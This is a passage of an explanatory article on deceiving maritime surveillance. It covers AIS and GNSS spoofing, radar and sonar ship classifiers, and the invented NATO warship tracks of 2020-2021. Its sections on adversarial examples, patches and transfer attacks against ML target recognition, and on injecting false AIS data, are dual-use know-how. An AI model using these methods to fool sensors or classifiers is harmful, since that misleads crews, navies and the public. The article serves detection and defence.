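# Deceiving maritime AI: false ship positions, decoys, camouflage and adversarial examples

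## How ships are tracked, recognised and targeted, and how that can be deceived

Maritime surveillance means finding, identifying and tracking ships and submarines. Navies, coast guards and commercial analysts do it to prevent collisions, police fishing, enforce sanctions and, in war, choose targets. They use radio reports that ships broadcast about themselves, along with radar, sonar and cameras. They increasingly use machine learning, in which software learns rules from labelled examples, to detect and identify vessels in this data.

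All of these sources can be deceived. Unknown parties have made public tracking maps show warships in waters the ships never entered, hostile transmitters have given merchant crews false satellite positions, and navies have painted hulls to mislead observers. Researchers have altered radar images and recordings of ship noise so that a model misclassified the vessel. How hard a source is to deceive depends first on whether it measures the ship itself or relays what the ship reports.

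### What each sensor measures

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) uses a transponder on board to broadcast the ship's identity, type, position, course and speed by VHF radio, and receivers accept the report without checking it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size (IMO, *AIS transponders*). Crews must keep the system on unless an international agreement protects their navigational information. Warships are exempt. *Position, Navigation, and Timing Weaponization in the Maritime Domain* (Zorri and Kessler, 2024) notes that large US military vessels carry transceivers, but most of these don't transmit most of the time.

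A ship under way sends its position every 2 to 10 seconds, and one at anchor every 3 minutes, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority. Other ships can usually receive the signal from about 20 nautical miles away. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a study of how to detect false positions, estimates that shore stations can receive it from roughly 200 kilometres. Satellites cover part of the open ocean. A gap in a ship's reports is therefore weak evidence that the ship is hiding, since it may be out of range or exempt.

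An AIS message contains no proof of who sent it. It identifies the ship by a number, the MMSI, and a transmitter can send any number. One remedy is a digital signature. The sender signs with a secret key, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and a signed timestamp stops an impostor from replaying an old recording. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a test in September 2024, when researchers at the General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland, which look after buoys and lights, broadcast a signed navigation mark from a laboratory beside the port of Felixstowe. A test receiver aboard a ship verified the mark. The ship's own equipment displayed the mark normally but could not read the signature, so ships would need new receivers to benefit from the scheme.

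The other repair works on today's messages. Small imperfections in a transmitter's electronics leave a trace on each burst, and Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, use that trace as a fingerprint. Their receiver at the Istanbul Strait groups bursts by the identity they claim. A neural network turns each burst into a list of numbers, and the system measures how far that list lies from stored examples of the claimed ship. From this distance it computes $p_t$, the share of genuine bursts that look at least as odd, and keeps a running total:

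$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \log\frac{\alpha}{p_t}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed level of oddness. Typical bursts pull the total towards zero, odd ones push it up, and crossing a threshold triggers an alarm. When a known transmitter claimed another known ship's identity, the test ranked the impostor as more suspicious than a genuine sender about 99 times in 100. A test that checked only whether the hardware was familiar did no better than chance. Because fingerprints drift, a threshold set for unknown transmitters on the first day would have given a false-alarm rate of 20.9% ten days later. After the team reset it on fresh genuine traffic, the rate was 5.3%, with 88.8% of unknown transmitters detected. The team left out opponents who can copy another transmitter's fingerprint. Both repairs verify only who sent the message, so a captain who reports a false position through the ship's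 own transponder passes either check.

The position in the report normally comes from a satellite navigation receiver, according to the US Coast Guard's *How AIS Works*. GNSS is the general name for such satellite systems, of which the American GPS is one. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time, and NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?* explains how a receiver turns the signal's delay into a distance. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the receiver's position, $\mathbf{s}_i$ for that of satellite $i$, $c$ for the speed of light and $b$ for the error of the receiver's clock, the calculation is

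$$c\,(t_i^{\text{received}} - t_i^{\text{sent}}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4$$

A receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to fix its position because it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and its clock error. The signals are very weak by the time they arrive, and the civilian ones usually carry no encryption or authentication. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver loses it, and the receiver usually shows that something is wrong. Spoofing supplies a false signal or report that the receiver accepts as real. A spoofed satellite receiver calculates a wrong position from the false inputs and displays it with no sign of failure. In March 2025 the IMO and the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications expressed "grave concern" at the growth of jamming and spoofing.

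Radar can detect a ship that transmits no signal. It sends out a radio pulse and measures distance from the delay of the echo. Resolution depends on the ratio of wavelength to antenna length, so a satellite using 5-centimetre waves would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) avoids the need for such a long antenna by combining many echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves. It works at night and through cloud. Smooth water reflects the pulse away and looks black, according to NASA's guide to radar images, while the upright faces of man-made structures bounce the pulse back, so a steel ship tends to show up as a bright patch on a dark sea. The image also contains speckle, a grain caused by many small reflectors inside one resolution cell, and the echo changes considerably with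 the angle of view.

Under water, sensors use sound instead of radio. Passive sonar listens for propellers, engines and pumps. *How is sound used to find submarines?*, from the educational project DOSITS, describes each type of submarine as having its own acoustic signature. Listening doesn't reveal the listener, but it depends on the target making noise, and modern diesel-electric submarines make little. Active sonar sends a pulse and times the echo. The distance to the target is half the delay multiplied by the speed of sound in water. Active sonar can find a silent submarine, but the pulse also alerts the submarine's crew to the search. Aircraft can use both methods through sonobuoys, floating sensors that radio back what they pick up. Several sonobuoys placed in a pattern can locate a target.

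Optical cameras record reflected light and infrared cameras record heat, for example from a funnel or an engine room, both without the ship's cooperation. A good photograph shows shape, colour, deck equipment and sometimes the name on the hull, which is more detail than radar usually provides, but cloud and haze can obscure the view. Cameras also record only the outside of a ship, which the crew can repaint.

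### From a contact to a decision

Suppose a satellite radar image shows a bright patch in a busy strait. Analysts call anything a sensor picks up a contact, and there are several steps between this contact and a decision.

A detector is a model that finds objects in sensor data and draws a box around each. A second model, the classifier, then names the kind of object in each box. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually build a classifier. They match each ship in a radar image to an AIS report from the same time and place, cut out the patch of image around the ship, label it with the ship type in the report, and train the model on thousands of these labelled patches.

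The training labels come from AIS. Awais and colleagues list missing transmissions and inconsistent messages among the weaknesses of the method, and a ship that broadcasts a false type would be mislabelled in the training data. Resolution is another limit, since a ship 100 metres long spans about five resolution cells at the roughly 20-metre resolution of the European Sentinel-1 satellites. Cargo ships also dominate the examples, so a model can reach a high overall accuracy while performing poorly on the rare types, which are the ones that matter to a navy.

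Distance complicates the classification of ships by sound, because the same vessel sounds different at different ranges. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) used one-second recordings from the Strait of Georgia in Canada, sorted into tugs, tankers, cargo ships, passenger ships and background noise. An earlier model scored between 93% and 95% when all its recordings came from a similar distance, but 84% when the distances were mixed, even though no one was trying to deceive it. The paper's own model, which learns its sound filters from the data, reached 96.63% on the mixed set.

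Tracking joins successive sightings into one path. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which owes more to physics than to machine learning. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, use one on AIS data. Write $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ for the filter's current estimate of a ship's position, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ for its estimate of the velocity, and $\mathbf{q}$ for the position that the ship reports after a time $\Delta t$. Each report then sets off three steps:

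$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{pred}} = \hat{\mathbf{p}} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}\,\Delta t, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{q} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{p}_{\text{pred}} + K\,\mathbf{r}$$

The filter predicts the ship's position by assuming constant speed and heading, then moves its estimate towards the reported position by a fraction $K$ of the gap $\mathbf{r}$ between report and prediction. The weight $K$ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the reports are more trustworthy than the assumption of steady motion. The velocity estimate gets a similar correction. A large gap is also a useful warning that something is wrong. Raymaker and colleagues flag a report that lies more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies more than 60 knots or puts the ship on land. They chose 5 kilometres because ordinary errors stay well below it. Once they had removed the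 impossible speeds and land positions, only 0.3% of gaps were larger. These checks detect impossible movement but not its cause, which may be interference, a lying crew or a faulty transponder. They also miss a false track that moves the way a ship would.

Sensor fusion combines the evidence into one judgement. In its simplest form it is Bayes' rule. If $W$ means "this contact is a warship" and $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the pieces of evidence, then

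$$\frac{P(W\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\lnot W\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\lnot W)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid W)}{P(e_i\mid \lnot W)}$$

If one contact in 51 in an area is a warship, the odds that a given contact is a warship start at 1 to 50. A radar length that is five times as likely for a warship as for anything else, and an engine sound that is twenty times as likely, multiply those odds by 100, to 2 to 1. This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent for a given type of ship. Ten stations that pick up the same false AIS message provide no more evidence than one. A contradiction between independent sensors is often the best sign of deception. For example, an AIS track may cross a patch of sea where a radar image from the same minute shows only water.

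A watch officer, a commander or a weapon makes the final decision. An anti-ship missile with an imaging seeker has to detect and classify targets itself in the last part of its flight, with little time for anyone to correct it. People also make mistakes. On 4 August 1964 the destroyers USS *Maddox* and USS *Turner Joy* fired on what their radar and sonar operators took for North Vietnamese patrol boats and torpedoes. Zorri and Kessler write that there was no attack, that no one on either ship or in any naval aircraft had seen the supposed attackers, and that officials did not examine known contradictions in the intelligence. Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on the basis of the reported attack.

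### Military systems on the public record

The best-documented military use of machine learning in this chain is hunting submarines. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has developed shared algorithms for the P-8, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reported the first use of British-supplied algorithms on American patrol aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz as saying that the partners could process data from each other's sonobuoys with a new algorithm. Sharing this data takes considerable trust, because it reveals what a country can hear and where it is listening.

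The partners first ran these algorithms on an Australian P-8A at Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In its *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Captain Adam Allica, who led the project for the Australian military, said the models collect, analyse and classify undersea data so that crews can locate and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone.

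A second system is the AI-powered sonar that the US Navy tried out against submarines in summer 2026, at the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). *Lockheed Martin, US Navy test AI-powered SensorMAX sonar at RIMPAC 26* (Singsit, 2026) describes the system, Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, as retrainable. If an opponent changes how a submarine sounds, operators can update the model with new recordings. This also gives the opponent some influence over what the model learns, since some of those recordings are of its own submarines.

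The partners' ambitions go beyond sonar. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discusses a system that would combine sonar, satellite, electronic, acoustic and open-source data, and warns that "Algorithms notice some patterns more readily than others". The official accounts of the P-8 work mostly concern speed, and speed trials cannot show whether a classifier is hard to fool.

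### Hiding the real and showing the false

Military deception hides what is real or shows something false, and often does both. A crew can hide a ship by switching off its transponder, quieting its machinery or painting the hull to blend with the background. A decoy can show a false ship by returning a radar echo like a frigate's. A tanker that reports a false position does both with a single message, because the report conceals its true location and makes it appear to be somewhere else.

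On an AIS map, quite different deceptions can look much the same, and telling them apart is most of an analyst's work.

| What happened | Who knows the position is false | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing: a hostile transmitter misleads the ship's receiver | The attacker; the crew may not | Many ships in one area jump at the same time |
| Self-spoofing: a crew falsifies its own reported position | The crew | One ship only; radar or satellite images show it elsewhere |
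| Invented track: no ship was broadcasting | Whoever made the track | Images show empty water, or the real ship in port |
| Borrowed identity: a transmitter uses another ship's number | The sender | Two places for one identity, or the wrong hardware fingerprint |

None of these signs is conclusive. Raymaker and colleagues rely on the first, because regional interference shifts the reported positions of many vessels at once, while a faulty transponder or a dishonest crew affects only one.

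An adaptive deceiver is an opponent who learns how the system works and changes the deception in response. Fog also degrades a camera's images, but it does not change in response to the model's errors. Machine learning normally relies on future data resembling the training data, and a test score estimates the error rate only while that holds. A model that scores 96% on recordings of ordinary traffic will get about four in a hundred such recordings wrong, but the score does not estimate its error rate for a vessel whose crew studied the model and then chose what noise the vessel would make.

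### Adversarial examples

The best-studied form of this problem is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The altered input is the original plus a small perturbation:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad f_\theta(\tilde{x}) \ne y$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a radar image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with its learned parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed. The bound is meant to keep the change small enough that a person would still give the image its original label. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) study automatic target recognition (software that identifies military objects in sensor data). They define the worst case as the altered image within that bound that maximises the model's prediction loss $L$, a measure of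 how wrong its answer is. Their limit allows each pixel to change by about 3% of the full brightness range. They argue that radar images are especially vulnerable because they are already noisy and low in contrast.

An attacker's options depend on access, which a Naval Postgraduate School study of sonar classifiers divides into logical and physical. With logical access, the attacker can change the data the model receives, for instance by tampering with an image file between the satellite and the classifier. With physical access, the attacker can change only the scene that the sensor observes. Physical access is far easier for an enemy to get but far harder to use well, because the change has to work despite speckle, distance, weather and a viewing angle that the attacker does not choose. An adversarial patch, a visible pattern meant to make a model miss or misname an object, suits physical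 access because it does not need to go unnoticed.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. They may have the model itself, with all its parameters, or nothing except perhaps its outputs. An attack built against one model sometimes also works on another, particularly when both were trained on similar data. This is called transfer, and it means that secrecy protects a model less than one might expect. How often attacks transfer has to be measured case by case, and a high success rate against a model the researchers had full access to is weak evidence that the attack would work on a navy's classified model.

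The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts attacked inputs into the training itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)$$

For each image in the training set $D$, the inner step looks for the most damaging change within the bound, and the outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model still classifies the changed image correctly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues report that this training often requires a larger model, which is harder to run on a small satellite. They also show that a radar classifier can be cut down after training, to one-eighteenth of its original size in the best case, while keeping most of its resistance to such changes.

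Their measure of resistance is accuracy against one specified attack within one specified bound. This suits an intruder who alters files and wants to stay unnoticed, but it is much less suited to a crew using paint and canvas. A tarpaulin over a deck can change a large part of the image by far more than 3%, and the training did not prepare the model for that.

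## Invented warship tracks on ship-tracking services, 2020–2021

Public ship-tracking websites are easy to fool because they display whatever AIS messages their contributors pass on. Between August 2020 and July 2021, someone used this to show warships on voyages they never made. Bjorn Bergman, who was a data analyst for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, uncovered the tracks. He describes the work in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*.

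Bergman had seen false positions before. Ships had appeared to cross Antarctica or circle in the Utah desert, but each time a real ship's transponder was sending wrong coordinates. The first tracks with no ship behind them were of yachts. In 2019 and 2020, groups of sailing boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although shore antennas had supposedly received their signals. Bergman puts the usual range of such an antenna at 60 miles at most. A search for the boats' names led to a website that ran simulated races. The organisers had generated realistic AIS positions for every entrant and fed them to a public tracking site, where the yachts appeared among real traffic. Such sites also pass their data on to other providers and to paid monitoring services.

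### From nine Swedish ships to nearly a hundred

On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish navy ships appeared to be on manoeuvres south of the naval port of Karlskrona. The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that the navy had confirmed the positions were false, and that there had been other false positions near Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic. The yachts' positions had been recognisably false because they were too far from land, but the Swedish tracks were where warships might well be, and at first Bergman could not tell them from genuine ones.

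The navy's confirmation gave Bergman a set of messages that he knew to be false. AIS messages contain the name, position, course and speed shown on a bridge display, as well as data that transponders use to coordinate their transmissions. In the full messages he found a pattern specific to the false ones. He left the pattern out of his published account, which makes it harder for forgers to remove and for other researchers to check.

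He then searched a global AIS database for the same pattern and found track segments for nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels. Almost every match was a warship, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. Merchant ships vastly outnumber warships in AIS data, so a common equipment fault should have shown up mostly on merchant ships.

To check where these ships really were, Bergman first had to identify them. Warships that use AIS usually broadcast a generic name such as "Netherlands Warship", so he relied on the MMSI, the identity number in each message. He compared each number's AIS history with dated photographs of warships in port that enthusiasts had posted online. Where the port visits matched the photographs, he could be confident that the number belonged to the ship pictured.

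The last step was to compare the tracks with satellite images from the same time, which software can now do automatically. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites take a radar image of any place in Europe about every other day and reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres. The agency's Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images with a resolution of 10 metres, but less often. Images coincided with suspect tracks for 15 ships from seven countries, and none showed the ship at its reported position. Bergman also checked the same vessels at times when their AIS messages looked normal, and each time there was a ship at the reported position, so it was unlikely that he had simply lined up the images and tracks wrongly.

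Fifteen out of fifteen is a strong result from a small sample. If the 15 were a random draw from the flagged ships, the share of wrong flags could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

The 15 were also not independent, since six appeared in a single flotilla. The figure of nearly a hundred is therefore a well-supported estimate, and some of those ships may really have been where AIS showed them.

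### The flotilla off Ireland and the survey ship

On 17 September 2020, AIS showed a flotilla of six ships about 20 miles off the Irish coast: the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, the British warships HMS *Duncan* and HMS *Albion*, two Dutch ships and a Belgian frigate. In a Sentinel-2 image, the 283-metre carrier would span about 28 pixels and the smallest ship would span 12, but the image for that date shows none of them. Photographs and news reports placed all six in port elsewhere. According to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, the British Ministry of Defence later confirmed that someone had manipulated tracking data to place ships of the carrier's group "in areas where they were not", but said there had been no operational impact.

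The second example is the USNS *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship. Between 17 and 23 September 2020 its reported track ran through the North Sea and into the Baltic. A Sentinel-1 radar image from 18 September shows no ship at the reported position, although two Norwegian trawlers of 35 and 27 metres are clearly visible nearby. Since the radar detected these smaller ships, rough seas cannot explain the *Heezen*'s absence. On 27 September a message without the false pattern put the *Heezen* off Virginia, shortly before it docked at Norfolk. The shortest line from the mouth of the Baltic to Norfolk is about 3,500 nautical miles, so the ship would have had to average more than 36 knots for four days.

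### Why it mattered that only shore stations reported the ships

The suspect positions came only from shore stations, never from satellites, which is the best clue to how the tracks entered the data. A real transponder broadcasts in all directions, so a satellite would normally receive some of its messages over several days at sea. Satellites do miss many messages in crowded waters, where transmissions overlap. That could explain one missed ship, but is unlikely to explain nearly a hundred over eleven months.

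Some stations also reported ships that were much too far away for them to detect. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away, which is well beyond Bergman's 60 miles and also beyond the roughly 200 kilometres that *SeaSpoofFinder* allows. Most likely, there was no radio signal, and someone inserted ready-made messages into the data on its way from the shore stations to the websites. Bergman described this possibility to Bateman (2021) in *HMS Defender*, a Euronews article.

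He could not find where the false positions entered the tracking data. At first he suspected a single shore station, but they turned out to have come through several. Some came through receivers near the ship's supposed position, so a false radio signal remains possible in those cases.

### HMS Defender

In June 2021 the false tracks moved to the Black Sea. On 18 June the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* arrived in Odessa, Ukraine. That night tracking sites showed both ships leaving port and sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed them at the quay in Odessa, about 180 miles away, the whole time. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, the positions reached MarineTraffic from a receiver at Chornomorsk, near Odessa,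 and other tracking services received the same data, so agreement between the sites did not confirm that the tracks were real.

On 23 June *Defender* did sail past Crimea, with its AIS on. Its track ran about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile territorial limit, in waters that Russia claims and most other states regard as Ukraine's. Russia said its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which the British government denied. On 29 June tracking sites showed the American destroyer USS *Ross* and a Ukrainian patrol boat five miles off Crimea in the middle of the night. The US Navy confirmed that the destroyer had been in port in Odessa from 27 June until the morning of 30 June.

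Bergman worries most about what would have happened on 23 June if *Defender* had kept its transponder off. International law allows a foreign warship to cross another state's territorial waters in "innocent passage" if it moves continuously and quickly and does nothing military, such as flying helicopters or practising with weapons. The ship's exact path is therefore evidence of whether its passage was lawful. A false track could have shown *Defender* closer to the shore or manoeuvring threateningly, and Russia could have cited it to justify an attack. Bergman thinks the ship was probably broadcasting to document an innocent passage.

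Such a track is unlikely to have fooled the Russian forces, who had aircraft and patrol boats around the ship. It could have misled the public and foreign governments in the hours before anyone produced better evidence. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC that the military impact of the false tracks was limited because warships "in times of tension and war would never use AIS". Navies don't rely on AIS to find enemy warships, but a false track is harder for the public to disprove when the real warship has switched off its transponder, because the ship leaves no track of its own to contradict it.

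### Who made the tracks, and why

Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. A week after the *Ross* incident, Goward (2021), in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, listed possible culprits: Russia, a third party with some skill in radio, or the NATO crews themselves, who might have wanted to annoy or confuse the Russians. He wrote that the method might have been false satellite-navigation signals or imitated AIS signals that satellites picked up.

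Bergman's data, published later that summer, narrows down the possible explanations. Satellites had not received the messages. False navigation signals would probably have shifted the reported positions of other ships in the harbour too, and Goward himself noted that none seemed to be affected. Mischief by the crews would not easily explain why the same hidden pattern appeared in messages for ships of many different navies, including two Russian ships.

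The choice of ships and places is indirect evidence of Russian involvement. Of almost a hundred suspect ships, all but the two Russian ones belonged to NATO members or their allies. Confirmed and suspected tracks showed 11 of these warships entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or the disputed waters around Crimea. One track put the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters on 26 November 2020. Another showed USS *Laboon* passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships. The *Roosevelt* track was too short for Bergman to check against a satellite image, and in both cases he argued that a real incursion would have made the news.

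Other tracks fit this account less well. The two Russian warships appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters, and a British carrier off Ireland would be unlikely to provoke anyone. Bergman suggests that the less provocative tracks may have been tests, or attempts to make people distrust public AIS data. Anders Puck Nielsen, a naval analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, told Bateman that he interpreted the Sevastopol voyage as a warning to the two crews that someone knew their plans and was ready for them. In an interview carried by KENW (2021), Bergman said that someone had gone to "quite a bit of effort" to make the tracks plausible. They mostly appeared near ports and in busy channels, where a warship would normally switch on its transponder.

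Bergman guesses that the forger used a simulator like the one that ran the yacht races. If so, the shared pattern identifies only the software, because two people using it would have left the same pattern.

### Later impersonations of state ships

Later cases have mostly been cruder. In May 2023 false tracks drew a 65-kilometre letter Z, the Russian pro-war symbol, in the sea off Sevastopol. TradeWinds reported that the British Ministry of Defence attributed the Z to pro-Russian actors who probably wanted to raise morale, and pointed out that the ships would have been doing 102 knots. The 60-knot limit that Raymaker and colleagues use would have excluded these tracks. The false voyages of 2020 and 2021 were mostly at believable speeds and would have passed a speed check.

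Real state ships have also disguised their identity. In June 2025 the Russian corvette *Boikiy* passed through the English Channel with two tankers under British sanctions while broadcasting a generic identification number, 400000000, that other vessels had used before. Tracking sites displayed it as those vessels. The BBC's *Russian naval ship 'disguised' itself while passing through English Channel* describes how journalists identified it from satellite images of a ship of the right length and shape and from a webcam on a Danish bridge. A former Belgian naval officer told them that Russian warships normally turn AIS off when they want to hide.

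Around Taiwan, fishing boats seem to have posed as warships and patrol ships. *Silent Shadows* (O'Neil and Shats, 2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, traced a signal named "Russian Warship 532". From late August 2025 it repeatedly appeared and vanished in the Taiwan Strait, the East China Sea and the Yellow Sea, covering long distances faster than any ship could. On 17 September it moved in step with a Chinese fishing boat, *Min Shi Yu 07792*, and then disappeared. Several other fishing boats seemed to use the same identity at other times, which would explain the impossible speeds. Another boat from the same fleet broadcast as a Chinese law-enforcement ship, *Hai Xun 15012*, for weeks. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the institute judged that this was a fishing boat posing as a patrol ship, not the reverse, because the agency that runs the Hai Xun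 ships has played little part in pressure on Taiwan.

The evidence here is thinner than Bergman's. It consists of AIS data showing two signals travelling together and the absence of any report of a Russian warship in the area. O'Neil and Shats offer no satellite image of the boats. They suggest that China wants to test how Taiwan responds and to make Taiwan's picture of the surrounding sea unreliable. The Philippine coast guard's spokesman has made similar accusations, saying that a Chinese coast guard ship took on a fishing vessel's identity in March 2023 while following a Philippine patrol. The spokesman also said that in December 2024 China made a coast guard ship falsely appear very close to the Philippine shore, probably by transmitting from a dredger.

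Both kinds of deception continued in 2026. In September the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese survey ship near Taiwan of broadcasting false positions, according to gCaptain's *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026). AIS had shown the ship off south-east China and off Papua New Guinea on the same day. In November tracking sites showed a nonexistent Iranian tanker in the Strait of Hormuz, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

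### Who receives the false data

A message uploaded to a website looks the same on a public map as one transmitted by radio, but the two reach different people.

| Who uses the data | False data fed to a website | False AIS signal sent by radio |
|---|---|---|
| Crews of nearby ships | Not on their AIS display | Yes, as a ship on the display |
| Satellite receivers | No | Sometimes |
| Public tracking sites, and services that buy their data | Yes | Yes, if a contributing receiver is in range |
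| AIS archives, and models trained on them | Yes | Yes, by the same route |

The simulated yachts never appeared on the displays of real ships in the Atlantic, and the invented warships probably did not affect navigation either. If the fishing boats near Taiwan were transmitting by radio, as seems likely, nearby crews would have seen a Russian warship on their displays. They could have checked by radar or by looking out of the window, but an analyst abroad who works only from AIS cannot.

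Archives of AIS data keep the false messages long after webcam images have shown them to be false. Companies use this old data to study trade and port performance. Cooper calculates in *New developments in the use and manipulation of maritime trajectory data* that a ship reporting every 10 seconds generates 3 million records a year, so a hundred short false tracks are a tiny share of an archive. But because warships rarely transmit, those tracks could be a noticeable share of its data on warships.

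The harm an invented track does to a model depends on the model's training data. For a radar classifier whose training labels come from AIS, like those Awais and colleagues describe, an invented track over empty water does little damage because there is no ship to label. The damage is greater if a real ship is near the false position and receives the warship's label. A model that learns normal traffic from AIS alone has no other data to check the track against. It would learn from enough false destroyers off Sevastopol that destroyers often go there, and might then fail to flag a real one.

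Combining AIS data from several suppliers is a weak defence against invented tracks. Starboard Maritime Intelligence, whose data O'Neil and Shats used, applies machine learning to AIS data from three providers. This improves coverage, but the same false message can reach all three.

Bergman showed on past data that his query can remove from an archive the messages that share the Swedish pattern. It would miss tracks forged with software that leaves a different trace. To identify those, the archive's owner needs evidence from outside AIS, such as satellite images, which exist only for the places and times a satellite covered.

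## False satellite-navigation signals at sea, from the Red Sea to the Strait of Hormuz

Unlike the invented warships, GNSS spoofing misleads the crews of real ships. The position is already wrong when it reaches a ship's transponder, which then broadcasts it to nearby ships and tracking companies. One spoofing transmitter can affect hundreds of ships at once.

### How one transmitter moves many ships

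A satellite receiver solves for its position and its clock error together, and spoofing exploits this. A spoofer imitates all of the satellites from a single antenna, as Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*. Suppose the false signals describe the distances from a false position $\mathbf{x}_f$. They all travel the same extra distance $d$ from the antenna to the ship, so the receiver measures

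$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x}_f - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + d + c\,b, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the position of satellite $i$, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the receiver's clock error. Because $d$ is the same in all four measurements, the receiver cannot tell it apart from clock error. It displays the position $\mathbf{x}_f$ and sets its clock wrong by $d/c$. A ship 5 km from the antenna and another 40 km away therefore compute the same false position, and their clocks differ by only about a ten-thousandth of a second. As a result, spoofed ships pile up on one point or follow one another along the same line or circle. A second receiver on board is little help, since it usually locks onto the same signal and agrees with the first.

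The receiver passes its false position to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it to other ships. Humphreys considers this more dangerous than the error in the ship's own navigation. An experienced crew soon notices that its own position is wrong, for example because the chart shows the ship on land, and can steer by radar and landmarks. But the chart display also plots other ships from their AIS reports, which are wrong too. On a normal day, 130 to 150 vessels pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn.

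The heading in an AIS message normally comes from the ship's compass rather than from satellites, so if a ship seems to move north-east while its bow points west, its reported position is probably false.

### From a yacht to the Chinese coast

Humphreys built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008, and military officials at first considered the threat manageable. In 2013, with the captain's permission, his team used a spoofer aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean to gradually shift its displayed position. The crew corrected for what looked like drift and steered the yacht off its true course, and no alarm sounded. Humphreys and his student Jahshan Bhatti wrote in 2017 that a ship's officers could mistake such an attack for the effect of ocean currents.

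Later cases were much cruder. In June 2017 the receivers of at least 20 ships near Novorossiysk, a Russian port on the Black Sea, showed them at an airport. *Above Us Only Stars*, a 2019 report by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that analyses security data, counted 9,883 suspected instances of spoofing in Russia, Crimea and Syria since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. Many coincided with President Putin's travels. Humphreys thinks the aim was to protect Putin from drone attacks, in which case the ships were not the intended targets.

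A different pattern appeared in China. In July 2019 the crew of the American container ship *Manukai*, approaching Shanghai, watched another ship jump between the channel and the dock on the AIS display. Analysts found that the reported positions of many ships formed rings on the bank of the Huangpu river. Bergman, who later uncovered the invented warships, found similar rings at about 20 other places on the Chinese coast, many of them oil terminals. Nobody has publicly identified the source.

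### Searching the records of 367,000 ships

These investigations each began with a region or an incident, but Raymaker's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched the whole world for the same signature. They looked only for false signals that displace many ships in a region at the same time. Their data came from a commercial Spire Global feed of AIS messages, which satellites and ground stations received from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

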